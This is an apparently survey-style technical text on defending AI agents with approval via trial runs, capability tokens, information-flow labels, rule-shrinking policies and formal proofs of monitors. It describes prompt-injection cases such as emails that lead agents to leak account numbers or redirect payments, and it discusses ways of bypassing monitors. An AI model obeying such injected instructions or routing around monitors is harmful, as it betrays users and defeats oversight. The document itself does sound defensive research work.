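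The auto-mode test used Caper's approver model instead of Anthropic's own, so it didn't measure the product as sold. It does suggest that the missing information mattered more than the model's judgement. The researchers had corrected false positives in SABER's scoring. Under the original scoring, Caper's rate was 9.0% and auto mode's was 16.0%. Caper safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% for the agent without approval, because it declined or paused more of them.

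Showing the approver the observed effects helped mainly by preventing needless refusals. With observed effects, it blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. Without any report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of them and let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. When a model instead read the code and predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly lower than with real observations, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. A company that could tolerate many false alarms would therefore gain less from the trial run.

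The dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext don't test whether the approver understands the user's wishes. An approver that saw the command and the observed effects, but not the request, let harm through in 1.0% of these tasks and blocked no twins. A hidden deletion of source code looks wrong whatever the user asked for. Deleting the wrong one of two similar folders would be a harder case, because the approver would need to know which one the user meant.

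YoloFS shows why something other than the agent should judge a command's effects before they are committed. It lets the agent run a command, shows the agent what changed, and relies on it to undo any damage. Harm resulted in 3 of the 66 dangerous runs where the agent undid something, and in 33 of the 36 where it didn't.

Refusing a command early can also leave time for a better plan. In one task, the user asked for a database migration, and the command also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. Build 7's irreversible database update would also benefit from a trial run and review, provided the trial used a copy of the production database.

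The trial added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

Caper would handle the hook differently from Kairos, because it has to decide about each command before the agent takes another step. When a command adds the hook, the report shows the new file but not what the hook will do. If the approver allows the command, the hook's behaviour appears in a later report, when git runs the hook. Caper can undo that later command, but the hook stays in the project until somebody removes it.

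### Effects that can't wait

When the agent needs an immediate answer to a request, Kairos can only allow or refuse it. Caper avoids the choice by switching off the network, but some commands then can't show their effects. For example, the publishing script for build 7 would fail to reach the production server and might stop before the forgotten line that sends the newsletter. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. The script could then continue, although the placeholder might make it act differently than the real answer would.

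Effects on other people limit every such design. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions into transactions and guarantees rollback only for local state it can recover. The system can delay an email or a payment until the transaction commits, but afterwards it can only record the effect or try to compensate for it, perhaps by asking for a refund.

Systems that use speculative execution for speed face the same restriction. *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports making agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast by running likely next steps early on copies of the files. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a similar system that never runs an action early if the sandbox can't isolate the action's effects.

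The facts behind an effect can also go out of date while it is held. Ligatti and colleagues warn that an action may behave differently if the monitor releases it later. A held request therefore needs the same check that an old approval needs at the commit point.

Some consequences appear long after any reasonable wait. Kairos must decide about a held hook when the task ends, even if the hook has never run. If the production server sends the newsletter an hour after each release, neither system will detect the emails in time. Caper observes a single run, and a program whose behaviour depends on the date or on chance may do something else the next time. Caper's approver is told to consider whether a command sets up something to run later, but it has to judge this without having observed the later run.

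Kairos can discard a file but can't remove it from the agent's context, the text that its model works from. The context may also contain a stand-in reply saying that a request succeeded, so Kairos has to tell the agent about each refusal to keep it from continuing as if the request had gone through. *VST* (2026) describes a system that keeps a trial's results out of both its agents' memories and their data until the trial commits, and deletes the trial's working data if it fails. Kairos can't do this because it works with unmodified agents, whose memory it can't reach. Caper mostly avoids the problem by withholding a command's output until the approver has decided, so the agent never sees the results of a blocked command. However, the agent has to wait at every command, whereas Kairos lets it work ahead.

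## Can capabilities take the place of approving each action?

The designs described so far let an agent request almost anything and rely on an approver or a monitor to stop the wrong requests. A capability system instead limits what the agent can request. An agent that can publish only build 7 can't publish build 8 by mistake, so nobody has to check for that.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and gives its holder the right to use it. The term comes from *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965), a report on computers that run several programs at once. In its design, each running program has a list of capabilities, each of which names an object, such as a section of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it.

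Most computers use access control lists instead. Each object has a list of which users may do what with it. When a program asks for a file by name, the operating system checks whether the program's account is on the file's list. The program doesn't present any permission specific to that request. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority and compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone judged worthy. Coding agents normally run with ambient authority.

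In a table of permissions with a row for each program and a column for each object, an access list is a column and a capability list is a row. Miller and colleagues argue that this comparison leaves out how programs refer to objects. With access lists, a program needs a separate name for the object, such as a path, and anyone can write down a path. With capabilities, the reference is the permission, so a program can't refer to an object it has no right to use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

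### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story that shows why the difference matters. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it replace the billing information with debugging output.

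Every component had followed its rules. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority to use.

Having the compiler check the file name would have been a poor fix, because some users could legitimately send output to that directory and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. Tymshare tried letting programs choose explicitly between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

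With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output supplies a reference to another file. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching reference. A user with no access to the billing file has no reference to supply, and typing its name has no effect.

An AI agent is easily confused in the same way. It acts with the user's authority, but it gets some of the names it uses, such as paths and account numbers, from emails and web pages. If the agent pays an account whose number it found on a web page, it has applied the user's authority to a name that somebody else chose.

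Miller and colleagues don't claim that capabilities make such mistakes impossible. A program with two capabilities can still use the wrong one, and a program that tries every capability it holds until one works has the same problem as Hardy's compiler.

### Passing on less than you have

File descriptors are the most familiar capabilities, and one program can pass them to another. In lecture slides also called *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The compiler can't reach other files by guessing descriptor numbers, because a number works only if the program has received the file it stands for.

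Passing a capability on is called delegation, and passing on a weaker version is called attenuation. For example, a program allowed to read and write a file can open it read-only and pass on that descriptor. Tests by Li and colleagues showed that coding agents generally lack this step.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give a precise rule for agents. Suppose a parent agent may perform action a on resource r, up to b times, until time e, and may pass this permission down through d more levels. The permission it gives a child must satisfy

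a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The child can never do more than its parent, and because d falls at every step, the chain has to end.

A parent doesn't need to contact the issuer to narrow a permission. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses tokens called macaroons, which carry a chain of keyed hashes:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the Projects records")

Here HMAC is a hash function that also takes a key, and only the issuer knows the first key, k. The parent passes on the restriction and s₁ but keeps s₀. The child can add another restriction by hashing again, but it can't remove the first one, because that would require s₀. The issuer, or a service it trusts with k, recomputes the chain to check the token. With an ordinary identity token, an agent that handles projects would also have had the user's personnel privileges.

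### Build 7 as a single-use reference

Suppose the publishing service is the only program that holds the production server's password. When build 7 passes its tests, the service copies the tested files to a place where nothing else can write. It then creates a reference that can be used once to put those files on the production server, without running the database update. The release manager looks at the new site and gives the reference to the agent. The agent doesn't need to specify a folder, server or options in its call, because the reference already fixes them.

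| Earlier fault | What happens with the reference |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses build 8 | It can't, because it has no reference to build 8. The manager could still grant the wrong build. |
| The call includes the database update | The reference doesn't allow it. |
| A stray space splits an argument in two | The call has no arguments to split. |
| An automatic job rebuilds the folder | The copied files don't change. A reference to the folder would still have the fault. |
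| The agent runs the old deployment script | The script fails, provided the company has changed the old password. |
| The manager withdraws the approval | The agent can still publish, unless someone built in a way to disable the reference. |
| The publishing script emails subscribers | The emails still go out. |

In the notation from Wang's draft, approving an action means comparing the call c with what the manager agreed to. The reference limits the agent to one publishing call and removes the build's contents from the changeable state σ. The rest of σ, including the publishing script, can still cause unexpected effects.

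The same method can limit the script if someone rewrites or confines it so that it receives a reference to the website's files and has no network access of its own.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a slightly different token, which contains a hash of the action and a hash of the facts the decision relied on. If those facts change, the token can't be used for that action. For build 7, the automatic rebuild would therefore stop the release, whereas with the copied files the rebuild makes no difference.

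An agent that holds a reference also chooses when to use it. If a line in the release notes persuades the agent to publish immediately, build 7 may go live a day before the product launch. The manager could prevent this by making the reference valid only from a certain time.

Capabilities don't save the manager any work on a single release, since one grant replaces one approval. They save work when one reference covers many actions, such as all changes inside one folder, but then the manager doesn't see each action. The reference works like a sandbox whose boundary B fits the task closely, and anything the agent does inside B goes ahead.

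### Does possession count as a check?

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access for authority. Hardy writes that when a program uses a capability, "no authority checking mechanisms are executed". The system does confirm that the program has the reference, as the kernel does whenever a program uses a descriptor. But the kernel doesn't check whether the person who granted access would still grant it. On Unix, for example, revoking a user's permission to read a file doesn't affect a program that already has the file open.

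Capabilities therefore enforce half of the principle very well, because an agent cannot reach an object without a reference to it. They enforce the other half less well, because a capability is the remembered result of an earlier check, and Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to update such results whenever authority changed.

The manager can revoke the agent's access with a method that Redell described in 1974, which Miller and colleagues cite in reply to critics who used to say that capability systems couldn't support revocation. The manager gives the agent a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes each request to the publishing service, and keeps a second reference that can switch the forwarder off. Miller and colleagues concede that the agent still has its reference after the forwarder is off, but that reference no longer works, and neither does any copy the agent has given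 away. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the supposed proofs that capabilities can't support revocation to analyses that covered only how references were arranged.

In a mailing-list exchange quoted by Frantz (2015), Jerry Leichter complained that *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering each complaint with an extension of the model. That seems too harsh about the forwarder, an ordinary program that was nearly thirty years old when the paper appeared. But somebody has to put the forwarder in place before granting access, and the manager can still act too late, as with the reservations described earlier.

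Many capability designs for agents add a fresh check to every call. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) checks each token's signature, sender and restrictions, and whether anyone has revoked it. *Agent libOS* (2026) also compares each operation with the agent's identity, the task's limits and the remaining budget. These designs satisfy complete mediation more literally than an open file does, as long as the agent cannot bypass the check. But they again depend on a monitor, so the earlier questions about its size and position still apply.

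### Tokens that leak and grants that nobody can list

Another objection is that anyone who holds a capability can give it to anyone else. Miller and colleagues reply that in a proper capability system, Alice can give Bob a capability only if she already has a reference to him. A designer can therefore isolate a group of programs by giving them no references to anything outside the group.

This answer requires a system that keeps references separate from ordinary data. Miller and colleagues accept that it fails where a capability is just a string of bits, because a program can then send the capability anywhere it can send text. Most tokens for agents are strings of bits, so a model that reads a token in its input can copy it into an email.

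Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao limit the damage by making each token valid for only one agent and session. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal without a tested system, would keep the keys in a separate module so that they never appear in a model's context. A harness could do something similar by keeping the references itself, as a kernel does with open files, and showing the model only a label such as "reference 3", which means nothing anywhere else.

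Capabilities also make it harder to review who has access. A company can read the production server's access list to see who may publish, but with capabilities it would have to search everything that might hold a reference. Miller and colleagues point out that access lists suit administrators because they name people the administrators know. But the lists treat every program a person runs as the same user. Capabilities suit agents better in this respect, because an agent that exists for ten minutes fits badly on such a list, but the company still needs to know who can publish.

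The usual remedy is to record every grant. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system logs every permission it issues, delegates, refuses or revokes. It also analyses the policy before anyone uses it. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, the analysis covered all 28 pairs of permissions and confirmed that no agent could both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company. It also found that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer, because two of the policy's rules conflicted, which a person reading the rules one by one could easily miss.

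### A token for each call

In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, the agent asks for a token before each tool call and states its purpose. A policy engine refuses or issues a signed token, and a gateway checks the token before passing on the call. In their banking example, the token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must have permission to check the balance first, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request.

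The rule about recipients is necessary because the token covers transfers from the account in general, while the agent supplies the recipient's name. This separates the name from the permission, as in Hardy's compiler, so the system has to trace where the name came from. A stricter capability would permit paying only one particular plumber, up to €50, and accept no recipient name, but someone would have to create one for each payment.

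On AgentDojo, the system cut the success rate of injections from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining successful injections affected only the agent's written answer, which a monitor of tool calls doesn't control. The others used arguments or data fields that the policy hadn't marked for protection. Without an attack, the system lowered the agents' task completion rates by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Issuing and verifying a token each took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

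People wrote these policies in advance from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions. The results therefore show how well a carefully written policy can work for known kinds of task, and a company with unusual tasks should expect more refusals. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every anomaly, including a refused request, multiplies the score by 0.7. Three anomalies reduce it to 0.27, below the limit of 0.3, and the agent loses all its permissions. An honest agent that misunderstands the policy three times would be stopped as quickly as a hijacked one.

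No token of this kind can stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves this for monitors that ignore the content and quantity of what an agent sends. Suppose an agent may post release notes to a public page, and the monitor checks only the destination. The monitor can't distinguish harmless notes from notes that contain a password, so it must allow both or block both.

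### References that a compiler can check

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Hardy's kind of capability. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of making tool calls. A program that needs files requests one folder and receives a reference that works only inside a marked block of code. Scala's compiler records in each value's type which references the value can use. A function of type T → U can use none, while one of type T →{f} U can use the reference f. If a program would keep a reference after its block ends, the compiler rejects the program before it can run.

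The same types protect secrets. TACIT wraps a confidential file so that only functions of the first kind can process its contents. The agent can shorten or reformat a confidential report, but it can't send the report anywhere. When the agent prints the result, the user sees the real text, but the model receives only a row of asterisks.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using injections and direct requests for secrets. Neither model's output contained a secret when the files were wrapped. Without the wrapping, secrets appeared in 2 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5. The design is meant to prevent any leak, so the more useful finding is that the agents still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of the legitimate tasks with the wrapping.

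Writing typed programs didn't make agents noticeably worse at other work. In simulated customer service, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls, and they had to correct and resubmit at most 7.9% of their programs. On a set of real software bugs, the one model tested solved 41.7% with typed programs and 43.3% without them.

However, the customer-service test gave agents a function that cancels a reservation when given its number. The number is ordinary text, so the compiler would let an agent cancel the wrong customer's flight. The protection also weakens when an agent starts an outside program, as coding agents constantly do, because the compiler can't check what that program does. Finally, the design relies on the Scala compiler working correctly, and the compiler is a lot of code to verify.

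### Labels on data and rules that shrink

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses the word "capability", but its capabilities are labels on data that record where each value came from and who may receive it. Holding such a label doesn't give a program access to anything.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the release notes to the address in Dana's last message. CaMeL works as follows.

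1. A planning model sees the request, but not the message, and writes a complete program: fetch the message, extract the address, send the notes.
2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from Dana's message. Before sending the email, it checks whether the rules allow a recipient from that source.

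Instructions hidden in the message can't add a step, because the planner wrote every step before the message was read. They can still change the address, which the labels are meant to detect. In effect, CaMeL gives the interpreter a record of whose authority is behind each name, which Hardy's compiler lacked.

Agents complete fewer tasks when capabilities restrict them, as in the comparison by Hempel and colleagues. Odersky and colleagues found that TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every injection except one. They also note that CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as plain text.

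Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and put a changing list of rules between the agent and its tools. A rule might allow Slack messages to Alice and to nobody else. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes new ones as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

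A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An automatic solver checks, for all possible arguments, whether a change to the rules would allow any new call. If it would, the change needs approval. Even if an injection manipulates the model that writes the rules, the agent can't gain permissions without someone agreeing. The rules are closer to an access list than to capabilities, since the agent still refers to everything by name, but shrinking the set of allowed calls is a form of attenuation.

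With Progent, the share of injections that succeeded on AgentDojo fell to 1.0%, compared with 39.9% without it. On ASB, another injection benchmark, it fell to 3.9%, compared with 70.3%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests they automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step contributed little to the results. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion on AgentDojo, no injections succeeded.

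Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent and found a larger loss in task completion. With GPT-4o, agents completed 68.0% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks under Progent and 78.4% under the researchers' newer system, with similar protection. Progent's rules often allowed only the arguments that its model had predicted. The comparison favours the newer system somewhat, because people had written its policies beforehand while Progent generated its own.

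### Tasks that reveal themselves along the way

The permissions needed to publish build 7 are easy to list in advance, but that isn't true of every task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. The agent must open the email to learn that the task involves reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack. Nobody could have granted exactly those permissions at the start, and an attacker could write an email that requests more permissions in the same way.

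CaMeL has particular trouble here because its planner must write the whole program before it sees anything. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner wrote a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a browser that was already open. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each program never ran.

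With Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, this design solved 62 (57%) of the 109 tasks that the same model had solved without it within five attempts, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is the better guide for payments and other actions that nobody would want an agent to try five times. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. An alternative that consulted the planner after every step, while hiding what the screen showed, used 29.6 times as many.

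Foerster and colleagues also had to leave out CaMeL's rules about data, because a click at a screen position has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to. Without those rules, a deceptive page can still lead the program into the wrong prepared branch.

A cruder approach removes tools as the task proceeds. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, injections can't cause leaks if every tool they could call is removed before the agent first reads untrusted text. But the agent would then be unable to reply to an email after reading it.

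Progent handles such tasks by asking for approval when a rule change would let the agent do more. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. That is encouraging, but most AgentDojo requests state fairly clearly what the agent should do, and open-ended work would probably need approval more often. Each approval also matters more than a typical permission prompt, because it covers every later call that fits the new rule.

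A better-designed question could make these approvals easier. When a user says "cancel my stale job" and four jobs fit, the agent has to ask which one anyway. The harness could list the four jobs with their owners, let the user pick one, and give the agent a reference that can cancel only that job. The user then chooses a job instead of judging a command, and the agent can never cancel the other three. An "Open" dialog can work this way when the operating system runs it, because choosing a file also gives the program permission to read it. This approach needs trusted code that can list the choices, which is simple for jobs on a cluster and much harder for buttons on someone else's web page.

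## How much of this can be proved?

Whether a design relies on approvals, delayed effects or capabilities, some code has to enforce its limits, and the guarantee can be no better than that code. Anderson's third requirement was that the code be small enough for people to examine completely. The most thorough examination is a machine-checked proof, in which someone writes out a fully detailed argument about the program and another program, called a proof assistant, checks that every step follows from the ones before it.

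### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that controls access with capabilities. Klein (2009) reported a machine-checked proof that its C code matches a formal specification, which means that the kernel does what the specification prescribes and nothing else. The seL4 project's documentation describes later proofs that build on this one. On some processors, the machine code provably matches the C code. The specification also keeps programs apart, so that no program can change another's data, read it or interfere with its resources without authorization.

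A company could run an agent and its monitor as separate programs on this kernel. The proofs would help show that the agent can't tamper with the monitor, but the monitor's decisions would need a separate proof.

Such proofs take a lot of work. The original seL4 proof took 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. Designing, building and verifying seL4 took about 25 person-years, including research on new tools. At the same ratio of proof to code, the 194,000-line kernel under Son's gateway would need about five million lines of proof.

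In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code. In that time, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code, and in their assumptions about hardware and the compiler, so the assumptions deserve more suspicion than the proof.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The hardware has to work, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors have to be correct, and so do 1,200 lines of start-up code. No device may overwrite the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long something takes. Where nobody has verified the machine code, the compiler has to be right too, and Heiser (2026) points out that it has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs.

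The seL4 project (2026) reports in its July release notes that it fixed a possible crash in cache maintenance, which the proofs assume works correctly. The kernel didn't check whether a piece of memory was still in place before working on it, so an out-of-date capability could cause a fault. The same release fixed several problems that people found only when they tried to prove a new configuration correct. A proof for multicore processors is still under way, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

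A proof also can't show that the specification matches what people wanted. The seL4 developers test even their verified code, partly to check that the specified behaviour is what they intended.

### What would it mean for an agent to resist injection?

Some proofs about agents, such as the Tamarin proof of ASU and the Lean proof of commit-time authorization, cover a single mechanism. Proving that a whole agent resists prompt injection first requires a definition of resistance, and the obvious definitions are too strict. Requiring that nothing an outsider receives depend on the user's private data rules out an assistant whose job is to answer meeting requests with the times its user is free. Requiring that the model never obey an instruction in an email is also too strict, because if an email tells this assistant to send the user's free times, obeying it reveals nothing that a genuine meeting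 request wouldn't.

Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Let s and s′ be two possible versions of the user's private data. Let Lₐ(s, s′) be true if some message lets an attacker tell them apart by observing the real agent, and Lᵣ(s, s′) if some message, perhaps a different one, does so for the reference agent. The real agent is "relatively secure" if

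Lₐ(s, s′) ⇒ Lᵣ(s, s′) for every s and s′

In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the sender's site with the account number in the address. If the model follows the instruction, the sender's server receives one request when the number is 1111 and a different one when it is 2222. With the reference agent, which fetches nothing for this task, the sender can't tell the two numbers apart. Lₐ is true and Lᵣ is false, so the agent is insecure.

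In the secure version, the monitor takes away the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model may still attempt the fetch, but the monitor denies it. The sender sees nothing from either agent, and Alice gets her summary.

The definition does not penalise a defence for blocking useful work, such as sending a reply, because the reference agent works under the same monitor. Even a monitor that denies every call counts as secure, so evaluators have to measure separately how many tasks the agent can still complete.

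The method also supports binding an approval to an exact call. Suppose Alice approves a reply, but her approval covers whatever email the agent sends next. An injection can then make the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, so her reply never goes out. If the approval covers only the exact reply, an injected email gets through only if it is identical to that reply. Dongol proves that this is secure against an attacker who sees the messages and their order. An attacker who can also time each step may learn whether the private data matches the reply, because a match makes the reply leave one step early.

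### Unwanted actions as well as leaks

A defence that prevents leaks may still let an injection cause an unwanted payment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) therefore adds a definition for actions, relative integrity. It requires the reference agent to be able to perform any sequence of actions that an attacker can make the real agent perform, given the same trusted inputs but possibly a different untrusted text.

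For example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the agent follows an instruction to pay Mallory an extra £1,000, it violates relative integrity, because the reference agent makes only one payment. Following an instruction to change the payee to Mallory doesn't violate it, because the reference agent pays whoever the invoice names, though the user would surely object to both. Under this definition, the second problem is a fault in the plan, which takes the payee from the invoice. A list of permitted payees would fix it, and an approval card that shows the name might too.

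Dongol applied both definitions to a set of small example agents.

| Defence | Prevents added leaks | Prevents added actions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing risky tools when the agent first reads untrusted text | Yes | Yes |
| Removing them later | No | No |
| Returning them while the text is still in the model's context | No | No |
| Returning them only in a fresh session | Yes | Yes |
| Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it | No | No |
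| Allowing web requests only to a listed address | Yes | No |
| Having a separate model without tools read the text | No | Yes |
| The same, with labels that keep private data from being sent | Yes | Yes |
| Approval of the next use of a tool | No | No |
| Approval of one exact call | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts cover every injection of the kind modelled, while others cover only the injections in one example. Restricting requests to the listed address prevented leaks in two cases, but a different injection could reveal one bit by making the permitted request only when a secret has a certain value. The labels, which resemble CaMeL's, also blocked the legitimate reply. They track data but not how it affects the agent's decisions, so an agent in another example leaked information about a secret by using it to choose between two harmless messages. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to prevent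 this, but Dongol didn't model it.

An agent can pass both tests and still be plainly unsafe. For example, suppose a support agent is allowed to send order details only to a customer whose email contains the right credential, and a model checks for the credential. The model wrongly accepts an injected email that merely states that the customer has passed the check. The agent passes the test for leaks because the reference agent also reveals whether a guessed credential is right. It passes the test for actions because an honest customer receives the same reply. But the injected email works whatever the right credential is, while any one email to the reference agent works for only one credential.

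Dongol's third definition, relative robustness, rejects this agent by requiring the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce the leak and the actions together. The fix is to let the model find the credential in the email and have ordinary code compare it with the correct one. Dongol proves that this works whatever the model does.

These results apply to agents that follow a plan fixed by a trusted component before any untrusted text arrives. Most coding agents choose each tool call as they go, so they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The proofs about leaks also exclude tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine that an attacker runs.

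Claude Code helped write the proofs about leaks, which run to about 31,600 lines including definitions and examples. Isabelle, the proof assistant used for the main seL4 proofs, checked them. A faulty proof would fail that check whoever wrote it, but a person still has to confirm that the formal definitions mean what they should. Writing proofs may therefore become easy well before deciding what to prove does.

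### Monitors that rely on fallible detectors

A monitor's rules often depend on facts that code can't establish with certainty, such as whether a file contains personal data. A detector can estimate the probability, and the simplest monitor might treat anything below 50% as "no". Suppose an agent builds a web request from two messages. A detector gives a 45% chance that the first mentions a confidential client and a 25% chance that the second does. Both count as "no", so the monitor allows the request, although the chance that at least one message mentions the client could be as high as 70%.

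*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that handles each tool call in three steps and keeps the probabilities until the final decision.

1. It intercepts the call and uses written rules about the tool to predict the state that would result.
2. It evaluates that state by calculating an upper bound on the probability that it violates the policy.
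3. If the bound is within the limit, it commits the predicted state and the tool runs. Otherwise, it discards the prediction, blocks the call and returns feedback to the agent.

In the paper's example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to a vendor. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, the redaction has a 10% chance of failing, and file B has a 20% chance of being sensitive. The greatest possible risk is

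min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.30

If the three facts were independent, the risk would be

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

A company that blocks anything at 30% or above would stop the message under the first calculation and send it under the second. The first calculation is safer because failures are often correlated. A redaction tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so running it twice on the same file doesn't reduce a 10% failure rate to 1%.

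Calculating the exact worst case, R, soon takes too long, because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. The monitor instead calculates a quicker estimate, R′, which the researchers prove is never lower than R. With τ as the limit,

R′ ≤ τ ⇒ R ≤ τ

The shortcut can cause needless blocks, but it can't let through an action that the exact calculation would have stopped.

The bound is reliable only if someone has measured each detector's failure rate on representative examples and correctly described what each tool does with data. Even 100 trials without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%. The most demanding assumption is that attackers can't raise that rate. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest using detectors only on trusted input or training them to resist manipulation, but they don't test the assumption. An attacker who writes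 the file that a detector reads has a good opportunity to make the detector fail, so the bound is more convincing for accidents than for attacks.

The calculation took an average of 221 milliseconds on a benchmark of shell commands and 303 milliseconds on one of tool-using agents. It took 1.9 seconds on a third set of problems about leaks in cryptographic software. In the two agent benchmarks, the monitor blocked every action whose exact risk was too high, and at least 98% of its blocks were justified. This confirms that the estimate is close to the exact answer. The tests don't measure how well the monitor would protect a system in real use, because they used randomly generated probabilities and left out tasks too large for the exact calculation.

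Long tasks are a problem for any method this cautious. If an agent merges ten files, each with a 10% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk reaches 100%, compared with 65% if the files are independent. The monitor also has no rules for scripts the agent has just written, and coding agents write scripts all the time.

### Can a language model be part of a reference monitor?

A large language model can't be part of a reference monitor under Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can verify how it will decide in every case. Yet rules alone often miss what a user would object to. Son's gateway, for example, missed most of the dangerous calls when it ran without its model.

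Designers can keep the model outside the trusted computing base and limit what its answers can do. If the model can only refuse calls that the rules would otherwise allow, its mistakes can block useful work but can't weaken the rules. Kairos's oracle has more power, because it can release effects that the policy deferred, though not those that the policy refused. A proof that these limits hold needs to cover only the policy code and can treat the model as completely unpredictable, much as Dongol's strongest theorems do.

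This reply is only partly right, because the model's answer determines whether a deferred effect leaves the machine. By Anderson's own reasoning, that makes the model part of the trusted computing base for those effects. A designer should consider what would happen if the model approved every deferred effect, and can test this by replacing the model with a program that always answers yes. Any effect that would be intolerable in that case should go on the list of refusals or to a human approver. An irreversible database update is a good candidate, but a new file in a project folder probably isn't.

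Another approach, suggested by the support agent example, is to give the model a smaller job and let code make the decision. The model can find the credential in an email, which requires some understanding of language, and code can compare it with the correct one.

For ordinary mistakes, it is reasonable to treat the model as one more detector with a measured error rate. But injected text can raise that rate, which the method by Solko-Breslin and colleagues assumes can't happen.

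### Does every effect pass through the monitor?

Dongol assumes that the model can reach tools and untrusted text only through the monitor, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't bypass it. Neither proof would reveal the old deployment script that contains the production server's password. If that script still works, the agent can use it to change the website without going through the gateway, even though every theorem about the gateway remains true.

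seL4 comes closest to proving the assumption itself. Its developers can write down which program holds which capabilities, and on some configurations a verified start-up program sets up the machine to match. That description then serves as a list of the permitted routes inside the machine. It doesn't extend to a remote server, which will accept the right password from any program that has it.

Elsewhere, somebody has to compile the list, as Son did for the gateway. For build 7, the company would claim that certain accounts, scripts and administrative pages are the only ways to change the production server, and that the agent can't use any of them except through the gateway.

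The company can then test each claim on a copy of the server. With the gateway switched off, a tester tries every listed route from inside the agent's environment, and every attempt should fail. Dongol's proofs that a defence is insecure can also supply tests, because each proof identifies two versions of the private data, an untrusted message, and the difference an outsider would see. The seL4 developers focus many of their tests on the hardware interfaces that their proofs assume are correct.

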